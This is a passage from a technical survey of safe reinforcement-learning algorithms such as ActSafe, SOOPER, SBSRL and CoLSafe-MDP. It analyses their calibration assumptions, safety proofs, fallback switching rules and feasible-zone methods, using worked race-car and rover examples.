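Tokmak and colleagues object that L is about as hard to estimate as B. Fiedler and colleagues agree that the agent can't safely estimate L by experiment, since the experiments would already have to be safe. But they argue that people who know the machine can say how much the output can change when a knob is turned by one unit, while nobody can answer the corresponding question about an RKHS norm. Their argument seems right for tuning a few controller settings.

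The case is less clear for dynamics. Wendl and colleagues already assume that the user knows a Lipschitz constant for f\*, so the extra assumption would be a small one, and the safety argument works with any set of models that contains the true one. However, Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no limit E exists. Even with bounded noise, a single measurement cannot determine f\* more precisely than E, whereas a Gaussian process gains precision by averaging over many measurements.

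*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) uses online conformal prediction, which widens its intervals after a miss and narrows them after a success, so that the long-run share of misses approaches a target chosen by the user. This method needs neither a correct kernel nor a known B, but the user has to accept some rate of unsafe trials, which may be tolerable when, for example, a failure means that a robot falls onto a mat. The paper treats SafeOpt as the strict case in which the target is zero violations, and explains that SafeOpt can aim for zero only because it assumes a correct kernel and a known B.

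Neural networks have no formula for β_n. For these models, Wendl et al. and As et al. both point to post-hoc recalibration, citing Kuleshov et al. (2018). The general procedure is to count, after training, how often the model's intervals contain the outcomes in held-out data, then correct the stated probabilities until they match the observed frequencies. If the 90% intervals contain only 70% of the held-out outcomes, the user widens them.

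This calibrates the model in the forecaster's sense, on data like the held-out data. The car model would need no adjustment, since its intervals already cover 90% of the slow corners. The user would have to multiply the error bars by 78 at every speed to cover the true value at 8 m/s, and the data from slow corners give no reason to do so.

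## Why calibration and pessimism keep every episode safe

If the agent's model is well calibrated, the safety guarantee follows from a short argument that As and colleagues give in the appendix of the ActSafe paper. The argument combines a high-probability event, a worst case over models, a comparison between policies, and an induction over episodes. The worked numbers use a cost of at most 1 per step, a budget of d = 25, noise of σ_w = 0.1 and, unless stated otherwise, an episode of T = 50 steps.

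### The calibration event

The calibration event is that the true dynamics f\* lie in Q_n, the confidence set after n episodes, for every n. Under the norm bound B and the noise assumption, the width β_n ensures that this event has probability at least 1 − δ. In any run where the event holds, the remaining inequalities in the proof hold with certainty.

ActSafe keeps only those functions that have belonged to every confidence set so far:

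$$\mathcal{M}_n = \mathcal{M}_{n-1} \cap \mathcal{Q}_n .$$

If f\* lies in every Q_n, it also lies in every M_n. Taking the intersection keeps M_n from widening, even when Q_n does. At an input far from all the data, σ_n stays the same while β_n rises with the number of episodes, so Q_n can be wider there than Q_{n−1}.

### The pessimistic cost

The pessimistic cost of a policy is its expected total cost under the worst model that is still plausible:

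$$P_n(\pi) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \;\ge\; J_c(\pi, f^*) .$$

The inequality holds because f\* is one of the functions in the maximum. If P_n(π) is at most d, then π is safe on the real machine.

For example, a car 10 m from a wall needs v²/(2a) metres to stop from speed v at a deceleration of a. After some tests, the confidence set contains every deceleration between 4 and 6 m/s². Under the mean prediction of 5 m/s², any speed up to 10 m/s is safe, but under the worst plausible value of 4 m/s², the limit is 8.9 m/s. If the true value is 4.5 m/s², the real limit is 9.5 m/s, so an agent that trusts the mean and drives at 9.8 m/s hits the wall. A pessimistic agent stops in time, but it also avoids speeds between 8.9 and 9.5 m/s that are safe. Once further tests narrow the interval to between 4.4 and 4.6 m/s², its limit rises to 9.4 m/s.

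The inequality holds for all policies at once because the calibration event concerns only the dynamics. An optimiser can therefore try any number of parameter settings without using up any of δ, even for the 750,000-parameter policy that As and colleagues use in their image-based experiments.

### How far the cost can move between two policies

ActSafe's safe set grows outward from policies that it already contains, so the proof needs a bound on how much the cost can change from one policy to another. Let π′ be a policy in the safe set, π a candidate, and Δ_t = ‖π′(s_t) − π(s_t)‖ the difference between their actions in the state at time t. The bound is

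$$D(\pi,\pi') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi', f^*}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left( \min\{L_c\Delta_t,\, 2C_{\max}\} + T\,C_{\max}\min\left\{\frac{L_f\Delta_t}{\sigma_w},\, 1\right\}\right)\right],$$

where L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics. The expectation runs over the states that π′ visits on the real machine. As and colleagues prove that J_c(π, f\*) − J_c(π′, f\*) ≤ D(π, π′).

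To see why, let the hybrid policy H_t follow π′ for the first t steps and π afterwards. Then H_0 is π and H_T is π′, so the difference in cost between π and π′ is the sum of the T cost differences between neighbours H_t and H_{t+1}. Neighbours visit the same states up to time t, take different actions at time t, and then both follow π.

The different action at time t changes the immediate cost by at most L_c Δ_t and moves the centre of the next state's distribution by at most L_f Δ_t. The noise makes that distribution a Gaussian of width σ_w. If the two centres are much closer together than σ_w, the distributions nearly coincide, and the expected cost of the rest of the episode barely changes. This remaining cost lies between 0 and T·C_max, so by a lemma from Kakade and colleagues (2020), its expectation can differ by at most T·C_max times L_f Δ_t/σ_w. Adding both effects over all steps gives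 D.

### From the safe seed to every episode

The safe set starts as the safe seed S_0, and after each episode it takes in new policies:

$$\mathcal{S}_n = \mathcal{S}_{n-1} \cup \{\pi : P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d \ \text{ for some } \pi' \in \mathcal{S}_{n-1}\} .$$

For a policy π that enters through π′, the two bounds combine into one line:

$$J_c(\pi, f^*) \;\le\; J_c(\pi', f^*) + D(\pi,\pi') \;\le\; P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \;\le\; d .$$

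The seed is safe by assumption. S_n contains the policies in S_{n−1} plus new ones that satisfy the line above, so if every policy in S_{n−1} is safe, every policy in S_n is too. By induction, every policy in S_n is safe for all n, and ActSafe only runs policies from S_n.

The line above requires only that the pessimistic cost of π′ be low enough to leave room for D, and does not use the fact that π′ is safe. Each new policy therefore gets its own certificate, which stays valid because the true cost of a fixed policy does not change as the agent learns. The induction only carries old certificates forward. Only the seed policies rely on outside knowledge for their safety.

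The table lists what each claim needs.

| Claim | Assumptions it uses |
|---|---|
| f\* is in M_n for every n, with probability at least 1 − δ | norm bound B, correct kernel, noise with Gaussian-like tails |
| P_n(π) ≥ J_c(π, f\*) | none beyond the first claim |
| J_c(π, f\*) − J_c(π′, f\*) ≤ D(π, π′) | constants L_f and L_c, cost bound C_max, Gaussian noise with known σ_w |
| every policy in S_n is safe | the safe seed |

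The proof needs exactly Gaussian noise to establish the bound D, because that step depends on how much two Gaussian distributions overlap. As and colleagues also assume that all policies are continuous, but none of the four claims uses this assumption. With a squared-exponential kernel of length scale ℓ and k(z, z) = 1, the constant L_f need not be known separately, because the norm bound implies that f\* is Lipschitz with a constant of at most B√d_s/ℓ.

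### Why δ appears only once

In the appendix, the statements about pessimistic cost, new policies and the whole safe set each hold "with probability at least 1 − δ". All three refer to the same event, that f\* stays inside the confidence sets. When this event occurs, all three hold for every episode and every policy, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ, not 3δ.

Some of the statements, read literally, guarantee this only for each policy and each episode separately. That would be too weak, but the proof shows that it holds for all policies and episodes simultaneously.

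Wendl and colleagues also prove by induction that SOOPER is safe, but their induction runs over the time steps within an episode, and every step holds on a single calibration event.

### What the distance permits

The bound D is correct but very strict. Suppose L_c = L_f = 1, and the safe policy π′ has a pessimistic cost of 20, which leaves a slack of 5 in the budget. If π differs from π′ by the same small amount Δ in every state, then

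$$D = T\Delta\left(L_c + \frac{T\,C_{\max}L_f}{\sigma_w}\right) = 50 \times 501 \times \Delta = 25{,}050\,\Delta .$$

This is at most 5 if Δ is at most about 0.0002. If steering commands run from −1 to 1 and turn the front wheels through 60 degrees in total, a change of 0.0002 turns the wheels by 0.006 degrees. With T = 1,000, the episode length in the image-based experiments, D is about 10 million times Δ, so Δ can be at most 0.0000005, about eight times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1.

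The second term causes nearly all of this, and it grows with the square of T. One factor of T comes from adding up the steps, and the other comes from assuming that a changed action might affect the entire remaining cost. Sharper estimates, which use the exact overlap of two Gaussians and count only the steps that remain at each time, would allow about five times as much change, but that is still only 0.001 at T = 50.

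Less noise makes the bound worse. At σ_w = 0.01, the permitted change at T = 50 drops to 0.00002, and without noise D gives no useful bound for any change. This happens because the argument doesn't use how smoothly the future cost depends on the next state, and relies entirely on noise to make the effects of two actions hard to distinguish. The alternative is to follow the difference between the actions through the dynamics step by step. This would give a much better bound than D for a system that damps out deviations, but it can be far worse for one that amplifies them. If each step multiplies a deviation by 1.1, it grows by a factor of about 117 over 50 steps and by more than 10^41 over 1,000.

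A new policy π can differ greatly from the old policy π′ in states that π′ rarely visits, but only very slightly in ordinary ones, because D is an average over the states π′ reaches. One visit to a state where the policies differ completely adds at most 2 + 50 = 52 to D. With a slack of 5, π can do anything in a group of states that π′ visits fewer than 0.096 times per episode on average, or about once in ten episodes. At T = 1,000, this limit falls to about once in 200 episodes.

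If the slack stays at 5 and the agent expands the safe set once per episode, moving a constant action by 1 in equal steps takes about 5,000 episodes at T = 50 and 2 million at T = 1,000. Changing the action in rare states might take fewer episodes, but the expansion rule as written is still impractical.

SBSRL avoids comparing policies, but it needs a margin with the same T²/σ_w factor because its proof uses the same lemma on Gaussian distributions. Vignola and colleagues certify a policy if its cost stays below d minus this margin under every sampled model. The margin equals ζ√d_s T²C_max/σ_w, where ζ is the gap between the true dynamics and the closest sample. With four state coordinates and T = 50, a margin of 5 requires one sample to match f\* to within 0.0001 at every input.

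### A distance the agent cannot measure

Even with unlimited time, an agent could not apply the rule directly, because D(π, π′) is an expectation under the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. As and colleagues acknowledge that the expansion rule is "generally difficult to evaluate in continuous spaces", but they don't discuss this obstacle. The safety proof still holds, since it only requires that policies in S_n satisfy the inequality, but the agent still needs a way to identify those policies.

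The agent can replace the average over visited states with the largest difference between π and π′ in any state. This maximum can be computed without the dynamics and is never smaller than D, so the agent admits only policies that the rule would admit. However, it no longer lets the policies differ more in rarely visited states, which leaves the agent with the steps of 0.0002.

The agent could also run π′ on the real machine many times and average the results. This uses up episodes, and the estimate can be wrong, so the guarantee would have to set aside part of its allowed failure probability for that error.

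A better answer is to treat D the way the proof treats the cost, by taking its largest value over all plausible models. On the calibration event this is again at least as large as the true D, and it uses up no further probability. But it makes the comparison between policies unnecessary. Suppose the agent also removes from M_n every function that changes faster than L_f allows, which never removes f\*. The bound on the difference in cost then holds inside each remaining model f, with D_f denoting the distance computed under that model:

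$$J_c(\pi, f) \le J_c(\pi', f) + D_f(\pi,\pi') .$$

If we take the worst case over f on both sides, the pessimistic cost of π is at most the pessimistic cost of π′ plus the worst-case distance. So any policy that passes this version of ActSafe's rule has a pessimistic cost of at most d. The agent could check this bound directly, without finding a neighbour π′, and would find at least as many safe policies.

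### The set that implementations use

As and colleagues make the direct check in their practical version. They replace S_n with

$$\widehat{\mathcal{S}}_n = \left\{\pi : \max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d \right\},$$

which needs neither D nor a list of earlier policies. They write that this set lies inside S_n and that choosing from it therefore preserves the guarantee. The first half of that claim does not follow from their definition of S_n.

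As a counterexample, suppose the cost is 0.4 at every step, whatever the agent does. Every policy then has a total cost of exactly 20 under every model, so Ŝ_n contains all policies from the start. Let the safe seed be the single policy that always takes action 0, and consider the policy that always takes action 1. Their actions differ by 1 in every state, which is ten times σ_w, so the second term of D reaches its cap and D = 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550. The slack is only 5, so the second policy is in Ŝ_1 but not in S_1. The smallest valid constants for this cost, L_c = 0 and C_max = 0.4, still give D = 1,000. If the agent has only these two policies to choose from, the second never enters S_n.

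The intended comparison was presumably a different one. Q_n contains M_n, so the maximum over Q_n is at least P_n(π), and Ŝ_n therefore lies inside the set of policies with P_n(π) ≤ d. But S_n is not that set, because it admits a policy only through a neighbour.

The error does no harm to safety. On the calibration event, f\* is in Q_n, so for any policy in Ŝ_n

$$J_c(\pi, f^*) \le \max_{f \in \mathcal{Q}_n} J_c(\pi, f) \le d .$$

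This proof is shorter than the original. It needs the norm bound, the kernel and the noise assumption behind calibration, but not Lipschitz constants, a distance between policies or induction.

The practical set Ŝ_n requires a seed that is safe under every initially plausible model, whereas ActSafe assumes only that the seed policies are safe under the true dynamics. For example, a seed whose true cost is 5 but whose worst plausible cost is 30 belongs to S_0, and the agent may run it to collect its first data. It does not belong to Ŝ_n until the model has improved, and if no other policy qualifies, the agent has nothing to run. Vignola and colleagues explicitly assume a seed that meets the stronger requirement, with some margin. The guarantee on learning speed is also lost, because the bound on the number of episodes relies on a safe set that never shrinks, and Ŝ_n can shrink when Q_n widens.

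The short proof also requires the exact maximum or an upper bound on it. Q_n contains infinitely many functions, and no formula gives the worst one. Vignola and colleagues object that earlier methods, including ActSafe, lose their guarantees because they approximate the maximum with heuristics.

ActSafe's Gaussian process experiments use an approximation that can underestimate the worst-case cost. The agent simulates a number of trajectories, drawing each next state at random from the model's prediction, and takes the highest cost among them. Suppose the model predicts a car's position one step ahead with σ_n = 0.05. With β_n = 2, the confidence set contains a function that exceeds the prediction by 0.1 at every step, which puts the car 5 units further along after 50 steps. In the simulation, the errors are independent from step to step and mostly cancel, so a typical trajectory ends only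 about 0.35 units from the mean prediction. If the car really does move almost 0.1 further than predicted at every step, for example because its motor is slightly stronger than expected, almost no simulated trajectory will come close to the real one.

### When calibration fails

In runs where f\* leaves the confidence set, the theorem bounds neither the number of unsafe episodes nor the size of a violation. A 1,000-step episode can then reach a cost of 1,000, against a budget of 25.

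The way ActSafe updates its sets can make a failure permanent. If one confidence set excludes f\*, every later M_n excludes it too, even if new data bring f\* back into Q_n. A policy that enters S_n by mistake also stays there, since the rule only adds policies. Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues also intersect their confidence sets, so their methods share the first problem. The practical set Ŝ_n can recover from these errors because the agent recomputes it from the current Q_n. One advantage of intersecting is that an empty M_n proves calibration has failed, so the agent can stop. An implementation should check for this, because the maximum over an empty set is undefined, and a program that treats it as zero or minus infinity would certify every policy.

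Usually M_n won't become empty, and nothing in the algorithm signals the failure. A simple monitor could help by flagging any observed state coordinate that differs from its prediction by more than β_n σ_n + 5σ_w. If the model is calibrated and the noise is Gaussian, this happens less than about once in 1.7 million observations. But the monitor only reacts after the car has reached a state where the model is wrong. For the car that had only taken slow corners, this would be at 8 m/s with the tyres already sliding.

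A near miss need not be a disaster. If f\* is never further than e from the nearest function in a non-empty M_n, the lemma on Gaussian clouds gives

$$J_c(\pi, f^*) \le P_n(\pi) + \frac{T^2 C_{\max}\, e}{\sigma_w} .$$

At T = 50, a miss of 0.0001 adds at most 2.5 to the cost, but a miss of 0.001 can add 25, as much as the entire budget. Beyond 0.002, the bound is useless because it exceeds the largest possible cost of 50.

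Failed runs can also account for most of the average cost. Over all runs, the expected cost of any episode is at most d + δ(T·C_max − d). For T = 1,000, C_max = 1, d = 25 and δ = 0.05, this bound is 25 + 0.05 × 975, or about 74, nearly three times the budget. With δ = 0.001, it is about 26. Because β_n barely grows as δ shrinks, there is little reason to choose a δ as large as 0.05 when failures can incur large costs.

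A smaller δ protects only against unlucky noise, however, and not against a B that is too small or a kernel that is wrong.

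## What must be known beforehand, and how the agent keeps a way back

ActSafe, SBSRL and SOOPER start from a safe seed of policies, while other algorithms, such as CoLSafe-MDP, start from a safe region of states. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) illustrates CoLSafe-MDP with a rover on Mars. The rover's safe region could be the patch of ground around its landing site.

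| Algorithm | Known to be safe at the start | Must be safe under |
|---|---|---|
| ActSafe | a set of policies with expected cost at most d | the true dynamics |
| SBSRL | at least one policy with expected cost at most d − Δ | every function within B√k(z, z) of the prior mean |
| SOOPER | a fallback policy with expected cost at most d, averaged over starting states | every initially plausible model |
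| CoLSafe-MDP | a set of states | the true safety function |

ActSafe's requirement applies to the real machine, so a user can test it by running the seed policy. Suppose an episode has 50 steps, each step costs at most 1, and an existing controller has averaged a cost of 5 over N logged episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, its expected cost is at most 5 + 50√(ln 20/(2N)) with 95% confidence. With ten episodes, this bound is 24.4, which is within a budget of 25. With 1,000-step episodes and the same average and budget, the user would need about 3,750 episodes, because a single bad episode could cost 1,000.

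SBSRL requires the seed to have a low cost under every model in the set defined by the prior mean, the kernel and B. This can be computed without running the machine, but the result is only as reliable as B. The set is also much wider than the norm bound requires, since it contains every function inside the band, however erratic. Suppose positions are in metres, k(z, z) = 1 and B = 0.05. Under one plausible model, a parked car slides 0.05 m towards the tyres at every step, so over 50 steps the agent can't rule out a collision unless the tyres are more than 2.5 m away.

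The margin Δ must be larger than the amount by which SBSRL tightens the limit for its sampled models, so that the seed still passes. With d = 25 and Δ = 5, the seed's worst-case cost can be at most 20.

### Where a safe start comes from

In one of the two routes Wendl and colleagues describe, the user has a simulator μ_0 and a bound u(s, a) on how far its prediction can be from the real next state. The initially plausible models are then all functions within u of μ_0, and methods from robust reinforcement learning can train a policy that is safe in all of them. This safety depends on u being correct. As with B, u can be estimated only from measurements on the machine, and only in states where someone has already taken it. SOOPER also needs the bound to hold in states the fallback policy would never visit, because SOOPER predicts the fallback's cost from wherever the new policy has ended up.

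The other route is a log of recorded transitions. The user fits a model to the log and trains a policy with a penalty for leaving the range of the data. Wendl and colleagues did this in one experiment with 2 million transitions from a simulated navigation task. Vignola and colleagues initialised their race car with trajectories recorded on the real car. The user must then assume that the machine still behaves as it did in the log, and that the model's error bars are accurate outside the range of the data. In the navigation experiment, the resulting policies stayed within the budget when the researchers tested them, which supports these assumptions, but the training procedure doesn't prove safety under every plausible model.

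A third option is an expert's controller, justified by its track record. That record is good evidence for ActSafe's requirement but very little for SBSRL's, because a careful human driver may be safe on the real car and still crash under the worst model in the band. For a machine that already has a controller in daily use, the track record looks like the easiest premise to defend, as long as tyres, load and surroundings stay the same. A bound u that must hold at every state and action is the hardest to defend.

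An agent that starts with a safe policy may still need to learn a better one, because a safe policy can be useless. A parked car, for example, is safe if the tyres are far enough away, but it never reaches the goal. The seed also limits what the agent can learn. SBSRL's learning theorem covers only policies connected to the seed by a continuous path of safe policies.

### Finite worlds and returnability

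An agent that starts in a safe place can still leave it and get stuck. For problems with finitely many states, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define a policy as safe if the agent will be able to return to its starting state with at least a user-chosen probability. This probability averages over the agent's belief about the unknown transitions, so the guarantee is weaker than one that holds under every plausible model. The definition also doesn't protect against harm along the way, since a state counts as safe if the agent can leave it again. Finding the best exploration policy under this constraint is NP-hard (no known algorithm does it efficiently on large problems), so they optimise over a smaller set of policies guaranteed to satisfy it.

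Later methods combine returnability with a limit on each state. In CoLSafe-MDP, every state s has an unknown safety value g(s), and the agent may only visit states where g(s) is at least h. The agent knows exactly where each action leads. The rover's commands are therefore reliable, but it does not know which ground is safe. The race car differs because the positions of the tyres are known and its dynamics are not.

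Murali and colleagues don't use a Gaussian process. They estimate g with the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, which is a weighted average of the measurements taken within a distance λ of s. If N measurements lie in that range and all have equal weight, the error bar is

$$L\lambda + \frac{\sigma_w\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\Big)},$$

where |S| is the number of states, L limits how fast g can change and σ_w is here the noise of the measurements. With L = 1, λ = σ_w = 0.1, 400 states and δ = 0.05, the error bar is 0.25 after 10 measurements, 0.15 after 100 and 0.12 after 1,000. It never falls below Lλ = 0.1, because the average includes neighbours whose true values may differ by that much. In exchange, the method is fast. A new measurement changes the sums only for states within λ of it, so the cost of an update doesn't grow with the amount of data, whereas for an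 exact Gaussian process it grows with the cube.

The agent certifies new states with a Lipschitz rule like LoSBO's. A state s passes if some state s′ in the current safe set has a lower bound l(s′) such that

$$l(s') - L\,\|s-s'\| \ge h .$$

A certified state joins the safe set only if the agent can reach it in one step from the old safe set and can get back through certified states. A flat crater floor may have a good safety value, but it stays excluded if the rover can roll in and not climb out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits a state with g(s) below h. This guarantee applies to every step rather than to an expected total. It needs neither a norm bound nor a correct kernel, but it does need L, a finite map and exact knowledge of the moves. On grid worlds and Martian terrain data, the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as a Gaussian-process baseline,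 with no violations.

GoOSE, which Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause published in 2019, builds similar certified sets from Gaussian-process error bars and the same Lipschitz argument. It wraps another algorithm that ignores safety. When that algorithm proposes a state to visit, GoOSE takes only the measurements it needs to decide whether the state is safe. This can save many measurements if most of the map is irrelevant to the task.

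### Regions that hold the agent

In continuous problems with unknown dynamics, the agent can't list all the paths back. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017) instead use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that is zero at a resting point and positive everywhere else. If a policy lowers this measure at every step from every state where it is at most c, a system that starts in that region stays there and settles at the resting point.

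With an uncertain model, the value of the Lyapunov function has to fall for every plausible next state. Suppose the model predicts x_{t+1} = 0.8 x_t with an error of at most 0.1 x_t², and the Lyapunov function is |x|. Its worst-case next value is 0.8|x| + 0.1x², which is below |x| when 0 < |x| < 2, so the agent can certify the region between −2 and 2. If data collected in that region halve the error bound to 0.05 x_t², the region grows to between −4 and 4.

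To check the condition, the method covers the state space with a grid and adds a margin for the points in between. With 100 grid points per coordinate, a pendulum with two coordinates needs 10,000 checks, and a cart with a pole, which has four, needs 100 million. Each observation in SBSRL's race car experiment has 45 numbers, so the grid would need 10^90 points. Wendl and colleagues also criticise the method for relying on a manual reset of the system at every time step. The method must start with a safe initial policy that already stabilises the system in some small region.

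Koller and colleagues (2018) avoid the grid with model predictive control, in which the agent plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again. Every plan must be safe under all plausible dynamics and end in a terminal set, a region where a known controller keeps the machine safe forever. If the agent can't find a new plan at the next step, it follows the rest of the old one, which is still valid, and then switches to the known controller. So if a safe plan exists at the first step, one exists at every later step, and with high probability the machine never breaks the limit.

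Because every plan must end in the terminal set, the length of the plan limits how far the agent can venture. Suppose a car is controlled 60 times a second, its braking is guaranteed only up to 4 m/s², and its terminal set contains only states at rest. A 15-step plan lasts a quarter of a second, so the agent can certify speeds only up to 1 m/s. Driving at 3 m/s requires plans of at least 45 steps. Longer plans are harder to compute, and the uncertainty grows along them. Vignola and colleagues point out that such methods must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which on the race car would leave less than 17 milliseconds for each.

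Prajapat and colleagues (2025) use the same idea for exploration without resets. They assume the dynamics are known but the constraint is not, for example because the obstacles are unmapped. The agent goes to an informative place only if its plan also includes a safe way back, so it can explore in one continuous run. They combine this safety guarantee with a bound on the time needed to explore.

MASE needs no plan for the way back because it assumes an emergency stop that never fails. If a real stop fails once in 1,000 uses and the agent uses it once per episode, the chance of at least one failure in 500 episodes is 39%.

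Guaranteeing that the agent stays in safe states generally requires a bound on where the next state can be. Berkenkamp et al. and Koller et al. assume deterministic dynamics with noise only in the measurements, and the rover's moves are also deterministic. Under the Gaussian noise of the CMDP theorems, the agent eventually leaves any bounded region. Even if it keeps a margin of five standard deviations of noise on both sides in one coordinate, it has about a one in four chance of crossing the edge at least once over 500 episodes of 1,000 steps. This is a good reason for the CMDP algorithms to limit an expected cost instead.

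### SOOPER's switching rule

SOOPER doesn't certify the new policy π_n as a whole, but checks before each step whether the fallback could still take over within the budget. The agent draws an action a_t from π_n and computes

$$\Phi_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\gamma^\tau c(s_\tau,a_\tau) \;+\; \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t).$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far. Q(s_t, a_t) is a pessimistic estimate of the expected cost from now on if the agent takes a_t once and then follows the fallback. SOOPER does not search for the worst model to compute this estimate. It simulates the fallback in the mean model and adds a penalty to the cost of each step, in proportion to the model's uncertainty σ_n there. If Φ_t is below d, the agent takes the action; otherwise it follows the fallback.

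The table shows one episode of the race car with invented numbers, using d = 25, γ = 0.99 and a cost of at most 1 per step.

| Step t | γ^t | Discounted cost so far | Q(s_t, a_t) | Φ_t | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 | new policy |
| 30 | 0.74 | 4.0 | 12 | 12.9 | new policy |
| 60 | 0.55 | 9.0 | 20 | 19.9 | new policy |
| 90 | 0.40 | 13.0 | 28 | 24.3 | new policy |
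| 91 | 0.40 | 13.4 | 30 | 25.4 | fallback |

At step 91, the agent discards the proposed action and the fallback drives the car for the rest of the episode. The safety proof requires this switch to be permanent. The algorithm as printed repeats the test at every step and would return control to the new policy whenever Φ_t dropped below d again, so an implementer who wants to follow the proof has to record that the switch has happened.

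The realised cost can exceed the budget only in an episode with a switch, because Φ_t is never less than the cost incurred through step t. After a switch, the budget can be exceeded because the rule uses the fallback's average cost, and the actual cost may be higher. In the table, the car has incurred a cost of 13.4 when the fallback takes over. If the fallback then hits a tyre and stays wedged against it at a cost of 1 per step, it adds 0.40 × 100 = 40, and the episode ends at about 53.

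Wendl and colleagues bound the expected cost by considering the last action the agent accepted. Φ was below d when the agent accepted that action, and Φ already includes the pessimistic cost of handing over to the fallback immediately afterwards. They therefore conclude that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most d in every episode.

### Risks that leave no trace in the running total

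This conclusion seems to have a gap when the dynamics are noisy. Suppose the car has to pass 20 pairs of tyres. At each pair, it can squeeze between the tyres, with a 10% chance of a crash that costs 240 in total, or take a slow way round at no cost, as the fallback does. Assume the model is exact and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore discounting. Before the first pair, Φ = 0 + 0.1 × 240 = 24. This is below 25, so the car may squeeze through. If it succeeds, its cost so far is still 0, so it may squeeze through the next pair by the same calculation.

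Over 20 pairs, the chance of a crash is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and the expected cost is about 211, more than eight times the budget. The rule adds up costs that have occurred but not risks that the agent has taken and survived. The theorem's assumptions do not appear to exclude this behavior.

The proof treats episodes with and without a switch separately. For a switch at step t, it bounds the expected cost by the value of Φ at step t − 1. But that value averages over all the states the last accepted action could have led to, and the agent switches only in the bad ones. In the example, Φ is 24 before the crash, while the expected cost given a crash is 240.

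The same thing can happen because of the starting state, even without noise. The fallback has to meet the budget only on average over starting states. If its cost is 48 from half of them and 0 from the other half, its average is 24. The new policy may incur a cost of 24 from the zero-cost half, which raises the overall average to 36.

A different way of keeping the account would close the gap. Let V(s) be the pessimistic expected cost of following the fallback from s, and V̄_0 its average over starting states. The agent accepts an action only if

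$$\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\gamma^\tau\big[\,Q(s_\tau,a_\tau)-V(s_\tau)\,\big] \;\le\; d-\bar V_0 .$$

Each bracket is how much an action raises the expected cost compared with following the fallback, and this amount counts towards the sum whether or not anything goes wrong. If Q and V use the worst plausible model at each step, the expected cost of the episode is at most V̄_0 plus the expected sum of the brackets, because the values of V at successive states cancel. The total is therefore at most d. In the example, the first pair of tyres adds 24 to the sum. The second would bring it to 48, so the fallback drives round all the remaining pairs and the expected cost is 24.

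SAILR, a 2021 algorithm that Wendl and colleagues compare with SOOPER, already uses this quantity, called the advantage, to decide when to intervene. They object that SAILR's performance guarantee requires interventions to become rare over time, but comes without conditions that ensure they do.

The corrected rule would be more cautious than SOOPER's, since an agent that has survived a risk doesn't get its allowance back. The two rules behave similarly when costs arise steadily, as with wear, because the running total then reflects nearly all of the danger. They differ most when harm is rare and severe.

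### A fallback that is good from every state

SOOPER also assumes that, from every state, the fallback's expected cost under the true dynamics is no higher than that of the optimal policy, the one that earns the most reward within the budget.

A policy that minimises expected cost from every state satisfies this automatically, but finding one would require knowing the true dynamics. A fallback trained from the usual starting states may not satisfy it in other states. Suppose the optimal policy passes the tyres at 3 m/s by steering around them, and its expected remaining cost at that speed is 2. The fallback learned to drive at 1 m/s. At 3 m/s it brakes in a straight line, hits the tyres and incurs a cost of 30.

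The safety proof doesn't use this part of the premise. In the example, the estimate Q for reaching 3 m/s near the tyres is at least 30, so Φ exceeds 25 and the agent hands control to the fallback before it gets there, which keeps the car slow. Wendl and colleagues remark that if the condition fails, SOOPER converges to the best policy among those safely reachable with the given fallback. So a poor fallback reduces reward. Their premise also requires the fallback to add random noise to its actions, and this too is needed only for the learning result.

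Safety depends on Q being a true upper bound in all the states that the new policy can reach, including states where nobody has tried the fallback. A calibrated model provides the bound there too. If the model is overconfident at 3 m/s, it may wrongly predict that the fallback will brake in time, and the agent will switch too late. The fallback doesn't make up for a badly calibrated model, because the agent uses the same model to decide when to switch.

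The agent could test a fallback before relying on it by deliberately handing over to it at moderate speeds and comparing the measured cost with Q. Such tests can expose an optimistic estimate at the speeds tried, but they use up episodes and, like the slow corners in the car's log, provide little information about higher speeds.

### How the safe region and the model limit each other

All of these methods need data from outside the region they can certify, but they may collect data only inside it. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) analyzes how far an agent can get under this restriction. It assumes deterministic dynamics and a constraint that every state must satisfy. The model gives a set of possible next states for each state-action pair, and it is well-calibrated if that set always contains the true next state.

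A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state respects the safety limit and every possible next state is also in the zone, so the agent always has another safe action. A more certain model allows fewer possible next states and therefore a larger zone. The model in turn depends on the zone, because the agent can only collect data there.

They prove that a zone which is already the largest for the current model can grow only if the agent rules out some possible next state for a pair outside the zone. Data from inside can do this only if the dynamics are continuous in some way. Yang and colleagues assume a Lipschitz constant L, as GoOSE and CoLSafe-MDP do for the safety function. Their algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration or SEE, alternates two steps:

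1. Find the largest feasible zone for the current model.
2. Collect data throughout that zone, replace each set of possible next states inside it with the observed one, and delete every possible next state outside it that no function with Lipschitz constant L could produce.

The zone never shrinks and the model never becomes less certain. When both stop changing, the agent has reached the so-called equilibrium. With finitely many states and actions, this takes a finite number of rounds.

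Doing the deletion in step 2 exactly takes a lot of computation. A possible transition is kept only if one can choose a transition for every other state-action pair so that all of them are compatible with L and with each other. Yang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the clique problem, an NP-hard problem about finding groups of mutually connected points in a network. Their practical algorithm deletes only transitions that meet a simpler sufficient condition. It may keep some that exact deletion would remove, which makes the zone smaller but not unsafe.

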